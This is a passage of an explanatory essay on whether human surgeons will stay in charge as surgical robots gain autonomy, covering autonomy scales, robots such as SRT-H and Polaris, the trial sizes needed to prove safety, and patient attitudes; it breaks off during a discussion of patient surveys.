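# Will human surgeons stay in charge of surgery once robots can operate as well? Preference, liability and oversight

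## What it means for a surgeon to be in charge

In robotic surgery, a machine holds and moves the instruments. In most robotic surgery today, a surgeon steers every movement from a console, usually a few steps from the patient. Other machines carry out part of a procedure with nobody steering. For years, hospitals have used some that mill bone to fit an artificial joint and others that reshape the cornea with a laser. Surgeons, ethicists, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a human will still run operations once a robot can do them as well, and about what running an operation would then mean.

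Uday Devgan, an eye surgeon in Los Angeles, performed the first robotic cataract operations on human patients in October 2025. In 2026 he told the magazine EuroTimes that he was "100% certain" he would, within his own career, see an autonomous robot operate better than the top 1% of cataract surgeons. He said surgeons will still have to supervise every procedure, whether from a few feet or a few thousand miles away. Krader reports both statements in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, along with Devgan's comparison to a Tesla on autopilot, where the car drives and a person watches. Devgan expects the robot to make every surgeon as good as the best, rather than to relieve a shortage of surgeons by replacing them, although the surgeon in his comparison would only watch.

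Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot named Optimus, has a similar expectation but draws a different conclusion. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026) dates his interview on the podcast Moonshots to 6 January 2026. The host, Peter Diamandis, asked when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best humans. Musk replied, "Three years," and said he meant at scale, with probably more first-rate robot surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*, he argued that great surgeons are scarce, slow to train, short of time and prone to mistakes. He added, in a remark that Fortune (2026) also reported, that everyone would get better care than the President gets now. When Diamandis asked whether people should therefore stay out of medical school, Musk agreed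 that going was pointless.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". He argued that human bodies vary too much for accurate programming, that it will take years of comparing outcomes to show that robots are even equivalent, and that some surgery (plastic, burn and trauma repair) "borders on art". He also said that robots still could not drive taxis safely through city streets, but by January 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. His point about outcomes is stronger, because a robot may improve quickly, but surgeons can't tell how well it operated until the patients recover or relapse.

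Rory Stewart, a former British politician, answered Musk on X with a list, quoted in News Ghana's *Elon Musk Says Medical School Will Be Pointless*: reliability, cost, insurance, unions, public trust, and the many things surgeons do without a scalpel. Only the first item is about how well the robot operates. If a large trial showed that a robot matched the best surgeons, it would undercut most of Caplan's case but little of Stewart's. Devgan agrees with Musk about the robot's skill but disagrees with him about the surgeon's role. They can all hold these views without contradiction because "in charge" covers several jobs, and each person has a different one in mind.

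### Four jobs that usually fall to one person

A surgeon can be in charge of an operation by performing it, deciding what to do, supervising the person or machine that performs it, or answering for the result. In much of surgery one person does all four, so people seldom need to distinguish these roles.

A surgeon in charge of an operation decides what should be done, supervises the work and answers for the result, even when someone else does the cutting. For example, a consultant sees a woman with gallstones in the clinic, recommends removing her gallbladder and obtains her consent, but a trainee performs the operation. The trainee frees the gallbladder from the liver, then clips and cuts the small duct and the artery that connect it to the rest of the body. The consultant watches throughout, because the main bile duct runs close by and clipping the wrong tube can do lasting harm. If inflammation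 hides the anatomy, the consultant decides whether to carry on, stop or open the abdomen. If the trainee cuts the wrong duct, the consultant and the hospital have to explain it to the patient.

A robot could take the trainee's place and leave the rest of this arrangement unchanged, in which case the surgeon would have given up only performing the operation. If the robot also worked out which tube is which and where the clips go, it would be making some of the decisions, although the consultant would still have judged that the woman needed an operation. If the consultant were following several such robots on screens in another city, she would supervise each one less closely. In the most extreme case, a hospital could let the robot work unwatched and have the consultant sign the record afterwards. She would then be responsible for an operation that she had not performed, planned or seen.

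A surgeon's location doesn't determine whether they are in charge. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes telesurgery, in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient but still performs the operation. News coverage can easily obscure this. Human surgeons remotely controlled the two humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego described in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), but someone who read only the headline would think the robots had operated alone. It is just as possible for a surgeon to stand a foot from the table and do nothing but watch.

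Musk's forecast is mainly about performing operations, though his remark about medical school extends it to everything else surgeons do. Devgan concedes performing to robots but keeps supervision for surgeons. Stewart's "insurance" concerns answering for the outcome, and much of what he means by work without a scalpel is presumably deciding whom to operate on, when to operate, and when not to.

### Teleoperation and the levels of autonomy

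The most widely used surgical robot, the da Vinci, leaves all four jobs with the surgeon. It is teleoperated, meaning that the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms reproduce those movements inside the patient. It cannot act without a human operator, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, counted almost 7,000 da Vinci systems worldwide and more than 10 million procedures, so most people who have had "robotic surgery" were operated on this way. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues explain in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* that because the robot makes no decisions, its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, has been able to claim that responsibility lies entirely with the surgeon unless the equipment fails.

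For robots that do more, researchers use a scale based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the scale.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Makes every movement | A teleoperated robot, including one that scales down hand motion |
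| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement | Keeps continuous control | Software boundaries that constrain the instrument |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task by itself | Starts the task, monitors it, steps in if necessary | Stitching along a line that the surgeon has marked |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy | A robot that plans its own stitches and waits for approval |
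| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises | A "robotic resident" under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | Nothing that the robot needs | A "robotic surgeon", which the 2017 proposal called science fiction |

The surgeon's role changes most at level 2. Below that level, the surgeon controls the instrument continuously, and it stops when the surgeon's hands stop. From level 2, the surgeon gives a command and the robot carries on until it finishes or someone interrupts it. Levels 2 to 4 are forms of supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it or take over. Engineers say a person is *in the loop* when they approve each action before it happens, and *on the loop* when they watch and can intervene. A surgeon working with a level 3 robot is in the loop while approving the plan and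 on the loop while the robot carries it out.

Yang and colleagues thought that the treating physician remained in control "to a significant extent" from level 1 to level 4. They defined level 5 only as a robot that needs no human, which doesn't rule out a surgeon being present. A later version of the scale, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), explicitly allows a surgeon to supervise at any level and to intervene even at level 5. A level therefore describes what a robot can do without help, and a hospital can choose separately whether to have a surgeon supervise it. Devgan's prediction could come true with a level 5 robot and a surgeon watching every case.

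Lee and colleagues also counted how many surgical robots had reached each level. They searched the databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, for 2015 to 2023. From 37,981 records they identified 49 distinct robots and graded each by its most advanced capability. Forty-two (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Of the three at level 3, TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee replacements, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 positions the needle for prostate biopsies, the ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, and none removes an organ.

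The figures count models of robot, so they don't show how many operations took place at each level. A single popular machine could be used in more operations than dozens of rare ones combined. The reviewers also left out devices that treat the patient without an incision, such as robots for radiation therapy, and some of the most independent machines in hospitals belong to that group. The count predates the FDA's clearance of further systems, including Medtronic's Hugo and a robot from the British company CMR Surgical (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). Surgeons control both from a console, so they would add to the bottom group.

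No newer census seems to have replaced it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relied on the survey's 49 robots and identified no device at level 4 or 5 in clinical use. *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, cited the same survey. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a perspective by more than thirty surgeons and engineers, also found that nobody had reached the highest level and that commercial systems were at lower levels. The 2023 figures are best treated as a baseline, because they describe the American market before recent advances in AI had much time to get through regulatory review.

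### Three procedures that machines already carry out

Three procedures test the scale better than any forecast, because in each a machine already does the part that alters the patient's body. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) places all three at level 4. The reviewers of the FDA's records found nothing at that level.

In LASIK-type laser eye surgery, one laser cuts a thin flap in the cornea and a second removes tissue beneath it to correct sight. The surgeon chooses the parameters, docks the eye to the machine and supervises while the lasers run through a programmed sequence. Much as with any other instrument, the surgeon answers for the choice of parameters and for judging the eye suitable, though if the laser departed from its settings, the maker would have to answer for that too. According to News Ghana, Musk has pointed out that patients prefer the machine to an ophthalmologist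 with a hand-held laser. That is a good argument for having a machine perform the procedure, but it does little to support his view of medical school, since an ophthalmologist set up the machine for every one of those patients.

Bone milling gives the machine a larger share of the planning. With TSolution One, software drafts a plan from a scan of the patient's joint, and the surgeon reviews it and can change it. Once the surgeon has matched the plan to the patient's position on the table, the robot cuts the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) notes that the robot cannot distinguish one type of tissue from another. It makes the scheduled cuts, and the surgeon has to notice if anything other than bone gets in the way. Lee and colleagues observe that the risks of robots at levels 2 and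 3 are controlled by having the surgeon review and choose what the machine will do, which makes the surgeon responsible as the final decision-maker. They doubt that this will be enough for machines with more autonomy.

Radiosurgery involves no cutting. A robot such as the CyberKnife aims beams of radiation at a tumour from many directions, so that the dose adds up at the target. Here too, a computer drafts the treatment plan. A research paper quoted in The Register's *Robo-surgeons, self-driving cars face similar legal, ethical headaches* (2017) describes the surgeon as adjusting that plan beforehand and then making sure that the system works safely during treatment. The clinicians who approved the dose are responsible for it. Because nobody could perform this treatment by hand, a surgeon can only take over from the robot by stopping it.

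These accounts agree fairly well on who does what, but they give similar robots different level numbers. Gumbs and colleagues assign level 4 to a robot that cuts bone to an approved plan while a surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues put one such robot, TSolution One, at level 3, and *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts dental robots that prepare the jawbone in much the same way at level 2. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues list ROBODOC, an older bone-milling robot, at level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacements in 2000. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* describes ROBODOC as "fully autonomous" but adds that the surgeon must press an emergency stop if anything unexpected happens. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues put the CyberKnife at level 2 to 3, while Attanasio and colleagues list it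 among commercial platforms that have no autonomy.

Some of this is only a difference in numbering. The original scale puts teleoperated robots at level 0, but Lee's team reserved level 0 for surgery without any robot and moved teleoperation up to level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, therefore puts most commercial systems at level 0, while the FDA survey puts 86% at level 1, although both refer to the same sort of machine.

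The rest of the disagreement is more substantive, and a distinction that Attanasio and colleagues draw between "automatic" and "autonomous" systems explains much of it. An automatic system behaves predictably and can make small corrections, but it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system can cope with a large change by making a new plan. A laser carrying out its programme is automatic by that standard, even if the surgeon's hands do very little. Attanasio and colleagues do grade one commercial machine at level 2, the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet inside a boundary that the surgeon has drawn. Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy in their examples is programmed rather than learned, but their test is whether the machine or a hand changes the tissue. They even say that a cardiac pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", because it senses,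 decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

The laser's level 4 label is hard to defend under Lee's definitions. A level 4 robot has to select the best plan for the patient, adjust it during the procedure, and be able to finish without the surgeon stepping in. The laser carries out a plan that somebody else chose, which is level 2. Bone milling and radiosurgery are level 2 or 3, depending on how much weight one gives to the software's draft. But Gumbs and colleagues are right on the more important point that surgeons in several specialties already let a machine perform the decisive physical act and have kept their role.

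A single number describes this poorly. A technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which Nagy and Haidegger summarise, instead divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Generating and selecting are parts of deciding, executing is performing, and monitoring is the watching part of supervision. In these terms, the laser executes, while the bone-milling robot both generates and executes, and it matters much less whether either is "really" level 4. None of the four functions covers answering, which is reasonable in an engineering document, since no property of a machine determines who has to face the patient afterwards. *The robotic PIANO* comes closer to covering all four jobs. It recommends that developers describe each automated function separately and state who has the right to override it and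 which supervisor is accountable for it.

The 0 to 5 scale also leaves out how difficult the work is, which Nagy and Haidegger grade on two separate scales, one for the surroundings and one for the task. Bone ranks fairly low as an environment because it is rigid. Soft tissue that moves and changes shape as it is cut ranks highest, and stopping a sudden bleed ranks highest among tasks. All three procedures above are relatively easy by this measure. The eye is docked, the bone holds its shape, and the radiation team can settle the dose before treatment begins, so a surgeon can make nearly every decision before the machine starts.

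In gallbladder surgery, by contrast, nobody can approve the whole plan beforehand, because the surgeon finds out which tube is which by dissecting and decides where to cut next based on what the last cut exposed. A robot that performed this surgery would also have to make many of the decisions, and the surgeon watching it would be judging choices it had only just made.

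## What robots can do now, and what "better than a surgeon" would have to mean

Once a surgeon has dissected around the gallbladder and found its duct and artery, the next stage is more orderly, because the surgeon only has to clip each tube and cut between the clips. In 2025 a robot developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical did this stage by itself on eight pig gallbladders ex vivo (outside the body). *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

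### How the gallbladder robot works

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) runs on a da Vinci and uses two neural networks. The high-level policy takes images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons put inside the body, and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and produces the movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy processes the five latest frames every three seconds, and the low-level policy generates about two seconds of motion at a time.

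The first network also checks for errors. It outputs a yes-or-no flag and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". When the flag is on, the second network follows the correction instead of the original instruction. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier missing a tube and coming back to it. In another video, it reaches for both tubes at once until a correction directs it to just one.

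Both networks learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 recorded demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on 34 pig gallbladders. The researchers divided the stage into 17 tasks, which are one grasp, then three clips and a cut on each tube, with a return to the starting position after every clip and cut. To get many demonstrations from one organ, they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors short of closing until the final repetition. They also deliberately started some demonstrations from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, to record how to recover. Some press coverage said the robot learned from surgeons, but the demonstrations came from two research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident had trained.

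In the eight tests, the robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* adds that the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the network looks again three seconds later and can follow a wrong movement with a better one. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had altered the instruments so that they neither clipped nor cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison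 therefore covered movement and speed but could not show anything about injuries.

Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who speaks for the project, told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure", ZME Science reports. The paper's term, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate. People paused to reload the clips and change the tools. More importantly, people had already dissected the training organs until both tubes were clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. The robot's 17 tasks begin there, when a surgeon would already have largely settled which tube is which.

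### Living animals, pig eyes and model kidneys

Other groups have tested robots in vivo, meaning in a living animal or person. In 2025, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had a robot pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel in a live animal. The software learned to control the instruments in a simulator and was then transferred directly to a real robot, guided only by the endoscope's images. The university calls the work pre-clinical and suggests the robot could serve as a surgeon's "third hand". MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes worlds first clinical validation of autonomous surgery*, an announcement about the company that makes the robot, calls the same tests "clinical", although in medicine that word normally means that patients took part, and none did here.

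A more ambitious animal test followed in September 2026. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. It moved in with a grasper and a second instrument, closed the jaws on the tissue and cut it with an electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds per animal, including three to five seconds with the current on. In the fourth rabbit, the robot's arm was in an awkward position when the policy was due to take over, and a separate safety controller stopped it before the policy acted. The early stop is reassuring, but a hospital would still count this as an operation that the robot couldn't do, and somebody had to set up the other three operations.

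Robots are also doing well inside the eye, where surgery requires smaller movements than a human hand can reliably make. In tests reported in 2026, ARISE, a robot that injects beneath the retina and into its veins, had no failures in 60 injections in pig eyes outside the body and 48 in living animals. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than those of surgeons working by hand and 55% smaller than with a teleoperated robot. An earlier Johns Hopkins system that puts a needle into a retinal vein succeeded in 90% of pig eyes that stayed still and 83% of those that moved, according to Electronics360. EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* describes a partly automated injection system that succeeded on the first attempt up to 91.7% of the time in a study of 48 rabbits, but cautions that nobody has yet established an advantage in human patients.

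Cancer surgery poses a different problem because the robot has to cut around a tumour that it often can't see. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for removing a kidney tumour along with a thin layer of healthy tissue. As the cut deepens, that layer hides the tumour, and the kidney sags and shifts so that the scan taken before surgery no longer matches it. After each stage, the system photographs the exposed surface with a depth camera. A neural network, trained on simulated kidneys that bend and come apart realistically, infers where the tumour is, and the robot makes a new plan for a human to check. The robot removed eight tumours in a row with 77 cuts and never cut into one. The planned layer was 6 mm thick, and the robot was off by 1.6 mm on average. However, the kidneys were hydrogel models cast from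 patients' scans, with no cancer in them and no risk of fatal bleeding if the robot was slow.

Even bone surgery is harder for a robot that has to choose its own movements. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, trained a model on recordings of 21 real knee replacements to choose its movements from what it saw, rather than follow an approved plan. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, it averaged an 86% success rate. This was well above the other learned systems they tried, but no hospital would accept that rate from a machine that follows a fixed plan. Soft-tissue surgery requires a robot to adapt, and for now robots that adapt are less reliable.

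### What has happened in patients

The Polaris robot, which Devgan used for his cataract operations, is the closest of these newer machines to clinical use. Horizon Surgical Systems, a company that grew out of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), announced on 8 October 2025 that ten patients had undergone cataract surgery with it and none had suffered an adverse event. Five of the operations reportedly included steps that the surgeon only supervised, which would be a notable first. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) doesn't mention those supervised steps, and describes the surgeon sitting in a cockpit in the operating room and controlling the instruments inside the eye. The surgeon put in the new lens in every case, but it is hard to know how much of the rest of any operation the robot did unaided.

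Surgeons teleoperated the humanoid robots in San Diego, but the researchers there hope that robots will later work autonomously as assistants. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* describes an assistant that could fetch tools during the operation and clean the room afterward.

Nothing more autonomous seems to have reached patients since, apart from the bone, laser and radiation machines that hospitals have used for years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, found in September that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals. That month the da Vinci's manufacturer announced European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments are pressing and is useful only if a surgeon is holding the controls. In eye surgery, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026),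 in *Ultra–Long-Distance Robotic-Assisted Subretinal Injection for Submacular Hemorrhage*, studied whether surgeons could use a robot to treat bleeding under the retina remotely, in regions with few retinal surgeons.

### Why a dead pig's gallbladder is easier than a patient's

Bleeding is the most obvious omission from these tests. When a vessel tears in a living patient, blood covers the view within seconds, and the surgeon has to find the source while the patient's condition worsens. The SRT-H team put red dye on the tissue, and the robot still performed well even though dye was absent from the networks' training data. This tested whether an unfamiliar colour would confuse the software, but not whether the robot could find and close a bleeding vessel. The rabbits could bleed, but the policy was in control for about half a minute at most.

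Unusual anatomy is a subtler problem, because Hansen and colleagues discarded the roughly 10% of their pig organs in which the artery crossed the duct or split into branches. That was sensible for building a dataset, but the networks learned only from organs with two separate tubes, one on the left and one on the right. If a patient's artery crosses the duct, "clip the left tube" may be the wrong instruction. SRT-H's corrections would not help much there, because they fix the gripper's position, and the error would be in the plan.

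A surgical robot also has to reach the site. ZME Science notes that SRT-H's instrument cameras are too bulky for the narrow ports of keyhole surgery. Kilmer and colleagues chose open surgery, with the kidney already freed and other organs held out of the way, so that they could concentrate on finding the tumour. Removing the tumour is the step that cures the patient, but it is only a fraction of the work. In a real operation, someone first has to make the incision, clear away the fat and clamp the vessels, and afterwards has to repair the kidney, restore its blood supply and close the wound.

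How much any of this matters depends on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes. According to the SRT-H page, a long procedure gives errors more chances to occur. If each of the 17 tasks went right 99% of the time, independently and without any recovery, the whole stage would go right only 84% of the time. For the stage to go right 99.7% of the time, each task could fail no more than about once in 5,700 attempts. The eight test operations contained only 136 tasks, too few to confirm a failure rate that low. The developers were therefore right to put so much effort into recovery. It suits a missed clip, because the robot can try again, but not a cut into a tumour. Kilmer and colleagues explain that such a cut may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, by which time cancer cells may have spread. Their robot has to be right the first time, so it checks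 its plan with a human before each stage.

Krieger told Science Friday that the surgeon would be there to stop the robot and finish by hand if anything unforeseen happened. This is a reasonable design for a first trial, but it means the surgeon takes over the robot's hardest cases, which complicates any claim that the robot is better than a surgeon.

### Three meanings of "better"

Headlines about robots outperforming surgeons have appeared for about a decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* covered the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an earlier robot from some of the same engineers, which stitched pig intestine more consistently than surgeons did. Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, called the study a breakthrough but pointed out that humans had placed the glowing markers that guided the robot. He also noted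 that, instead of stitching bowel, surgeons often use a stapler that does the whole job in seconds.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* is more positive about this work, arguing that results like STAR's have moved the question from whether autonomy is useful to where it is useful. That seems right for stitching, but it skips over whether evenly spaced stitches and short instrument paths lead to fewer leaks and injuries. Patients would want to know that, and somebody has to check it, because such a reduction would make the precision worth having.

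Whether a robot is "better than a surgeon" also depends on which surgeon it is compared with. Devgan's benchmark is the top 1%, while a patient in a district with no specialist might reasonably compare the robot with a long wait. A recent paper, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, made its comparison clear, although its robot only assisted the surgeon. The same surgeon led every operation, all on model organs, working in turn with the robot and with human assistants of three grades, the top one a long-standing colleague.

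Even if everyone agreed on which surgeon to compare the robot with and which outcome to measure, "better" could mean that the robot does less harm on average, that it does less harm in every type of case, or that somebody has shown either of these to be true. People who forecast robot surgeons usually mean less harm on average, but they speak as though this had already been shown.

The average can hide a good deal. Imagine that 10% of patients have unusual anatomy, and that surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.2% of ordinary patients and 1.2% of unusual ones, which makes 0.3% overall. Now imagine a robot that injures only 0.05% of the ordinary patients but 2% of the unusual ones. Its overall rate is just under 0.25%, so it is better on average, and yet one patient in ten would be safer with the surgeon. (All these numbers are invented, but the pattern is what one would expect from a machine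 that trained on organs with the odd ones taken out.)

In that example, the best arrangement is for the robot to take the ordinary patients and surgeons the rest, which would cut the injury rate to about 0.17%, well below what either achieves alone. That works only if someone can tell the two groups apart in time. Some differences would be visible on a scan, but others appear only during the dissection, when either a surgeon has to be close enough to take over or the robot has to detect that it can't handle the case. ZME Science reports that the SRT-H team is working on estimates of the robot's uncertainty for this purpose. Better average results are therefore a weaker argument for doing without surgeons than they seem. The argument would be strong if robots did better in every type of case, but no soft-tissue robot is close to that.

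### How many operations it would take to know

By the usual convention, SRT-H's eight successes in eight operations show that its true success rate on organs like those is above about 69% (the rate *p* at which *p*⁸ = 0.05, a one-sided 95% bound). A robot with a 69% success rate would still get through eight operations without a failure about one time in twenty. SRT-H's true rate may well be far higher. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 25% for the rabbit policy, counting the aborted case as a failure, and 94% for ARISE's 48 injections in living animals. For Polaris, ten patients without an adverse event are compatible with a true adverse event rate as high as 26%.

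The kidney result can be compared with surgeons' own record. Kilmer and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons left cancer at the edge of the cut in 5.5% of these operations, and in which 18.7% of patients had some complication. A surgeon with that 5.5% rate would have a 64% chance of eight clean results in a row, so the robot's perfect score is about what one would expect from an ordinary surgeon. The robot also operated on gel models rather than patients, which makes its score even weaker evidence that it is better than a surgeon.

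Rare harms are much harder to test for. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of gallbladder removals. A robot's developers would need 998 operations in a row without an injury to show, with the same confidence, that its rate is lower. If one injury occurred, they would need nearly 1,600 operations. This would only compare the robot with a fixed rate, and the surgeons' patients may have been sicker or easier to operate on than the robot's. A convincing claim that the robot is safer therefore needs a trial that randomly assigns similar patients to a robot or a surgeon.

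For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of patients in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With rates of 0.3% and 0.15%, n comes to about 15,660, or more than 31,000 patients altogether. The trial would expect about 47 injuries in the surgeons' group and 23 or 24 in the robot's, and all the other patients would be there to make that gap believable.

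| Harm | Surgeons' rate | Robot operations in a row without it, to rule out that rate | Patients per group, to show that a robot halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication of kidney tumour removal | 18.7% | 15 | about 210 |
| Cancer left at the edge of the cut | 5.5% | 53 | about 820 |
| Bile duct injury (illustrative) | 0.3% | 998 | about 15,660 |

Showing that a robot is at least as good as a surgeon, rather than better, wouldn't take fewer patients. If the robot's true rate were also 0.3%, showing that it was no more than 0.15 percentage points worse would take about 20,900 patients per group. Testing for a benefit in a subgroup would take even more. In the invented example above, a trial would need about 3,900 patients with unusual anatomy in each group to show that a robot had halved their 1.2% risk. Only one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, so the trial would have to recruit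 about 39,000 patients per group.

These numbers are large but not unreasonable. Hansen and colleagues put gallbladder removals in the United States at more than 750,000 a year, so the 31,000-patient trial would need about 4% of them. Robots also have an advantage over surgeons here because every copy runs the same software, so a hundred hospitals could pool their results as the record of a single operator. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year takes a decade to reach 1,000, and nobody asks a newly qualified surgeon to prove a rate below 0.3% before starting. It is fair to object that this holds robots to a standard no surgeon has ever met, but a new surgeon comes with a long record of other people trained in the same way. One surgeon's bad habit also harms only that surgeon's patients, whereas a fault in the software would be in every hospital at once.

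Results can be pooled only while the software stays the same. Developers will want to improve it every few months, and a network retrained on new data may do better on most cases and worse on a few. There is no agreed way to decide how much of the old version's record should count towards the new one's. Freezing the software during the trial would avoid this problem, but the robot tested would be out of date by the time the results arrived.

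Supervision also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In any early trial on patients, a surgeon would watch the robot and take over when something looked wrong. If she stops it just before it clips the bile duct, the researchers record no injury, so the injury rate reflects the robot and the surgeon together. The researchers could count every takeover as a failure of the robot, but some takeovers would have been unnecessary, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones. Still, takeovers and misplaced clips happen far more often than injuries, so a few hundred operations would reveal a lot about them. They are probably the best early evidence available, though they don't measure the injury rate.

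Simulation might reduce the number of real operations needed to test a robot. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a model that generates video of what would happen if a robot followed a given policy, so researchers can test the policy without touching tissue. For SRT-H policies on three gallbladder tasks, the simulated and real results agreed almost completely, including on a failure to place a third clip. But the comparison used only nine real trials, three per task. That is too few to establish that the simulator correctly predicts an injury that happens once in 300 operations, and a model trained on recordings will have very few examples of such injuries to learn from.

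Some obstacles to proof have little to do with statistics. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports on a December 2025 meeting of surgeons, engineers, companies and American funding agencies, which identified two barriers as poor access to clinical data and the lack of a standard way to evaluate these robots. The report also pitches a new research centre with Wachs as its first director, so Wachs has a motive to dwell on gaps, but the experiments do show the lack of a standard evaluation. SRT-H's developers counted completed tasks, the kidney team counted clean margins, and the knee team measured how far each cut surface was from the plan. Nobody could use those results to rank the three robots or say which was closest to being ready for a patient.

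Much of the missing data already exists, because every movement of a surgeon's hands at a da Vinci console passes through the machine. According to *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, the manufacturer withholds the motion data that the Johns Hopkins team would need to train on real operations. The rabbit study got around this by putting sensors on instruments and recording demonstrations without a robot, which may solve the training problem for others too. But a robot could become better than surgeons some years before anyone knew it, because proving it would take outcomes from tens of thousands of patients. Hospitals, manufacturers and insurers would have to agree to collect and share them.

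## Do patients want a human surgeon, or the best result?

Suppose a trial of tens of thousands of patients shows that a robot causes half as many injuries as surgeons do. Whether patients would then choose the robot depends on why they had preferred a surgeon. Many people probably just believe that a human is safer. Some want a person they can talk to, who will look after them and whom they can turn to if the operation goes wrong. Others object to a machine cutting them open, however good it is.

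The trial should change the minds of people who believed surgeons were safer, provided they hear about it and trust it. It would not change a wish for human contact and recourse, or an objection to machines as such. Offering patients the safer robot together with a surgeon who explains the operation, stays in the room and answers for the result would help distinguish these two motives. Patients who want contact and recourse could accept, while those who object to machines would still refuse.

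Once everyone accepts that the robot is safer, only one of these reasons, the objection to machines, still requires a surgeon to perform the operation. A patient who wants contact and recourse needs a human to talk through the decision, keep watch and answer for the result, and a doctor who isn't a surgeon could do some of that work. Most surveys measure only how willing or comfortable people are, and any of these reasons could explain a reluctant answer.

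### What people say about autonomous surgery

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Some of their surgeons had used a teleoperated robot and some had not, and eight patients didn't know whether theirs had. The interviewers asked about "semi-autonomous" robots, meaning ones that carry out some actions without the surgeon's control, and 56% of the patients were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation with one.

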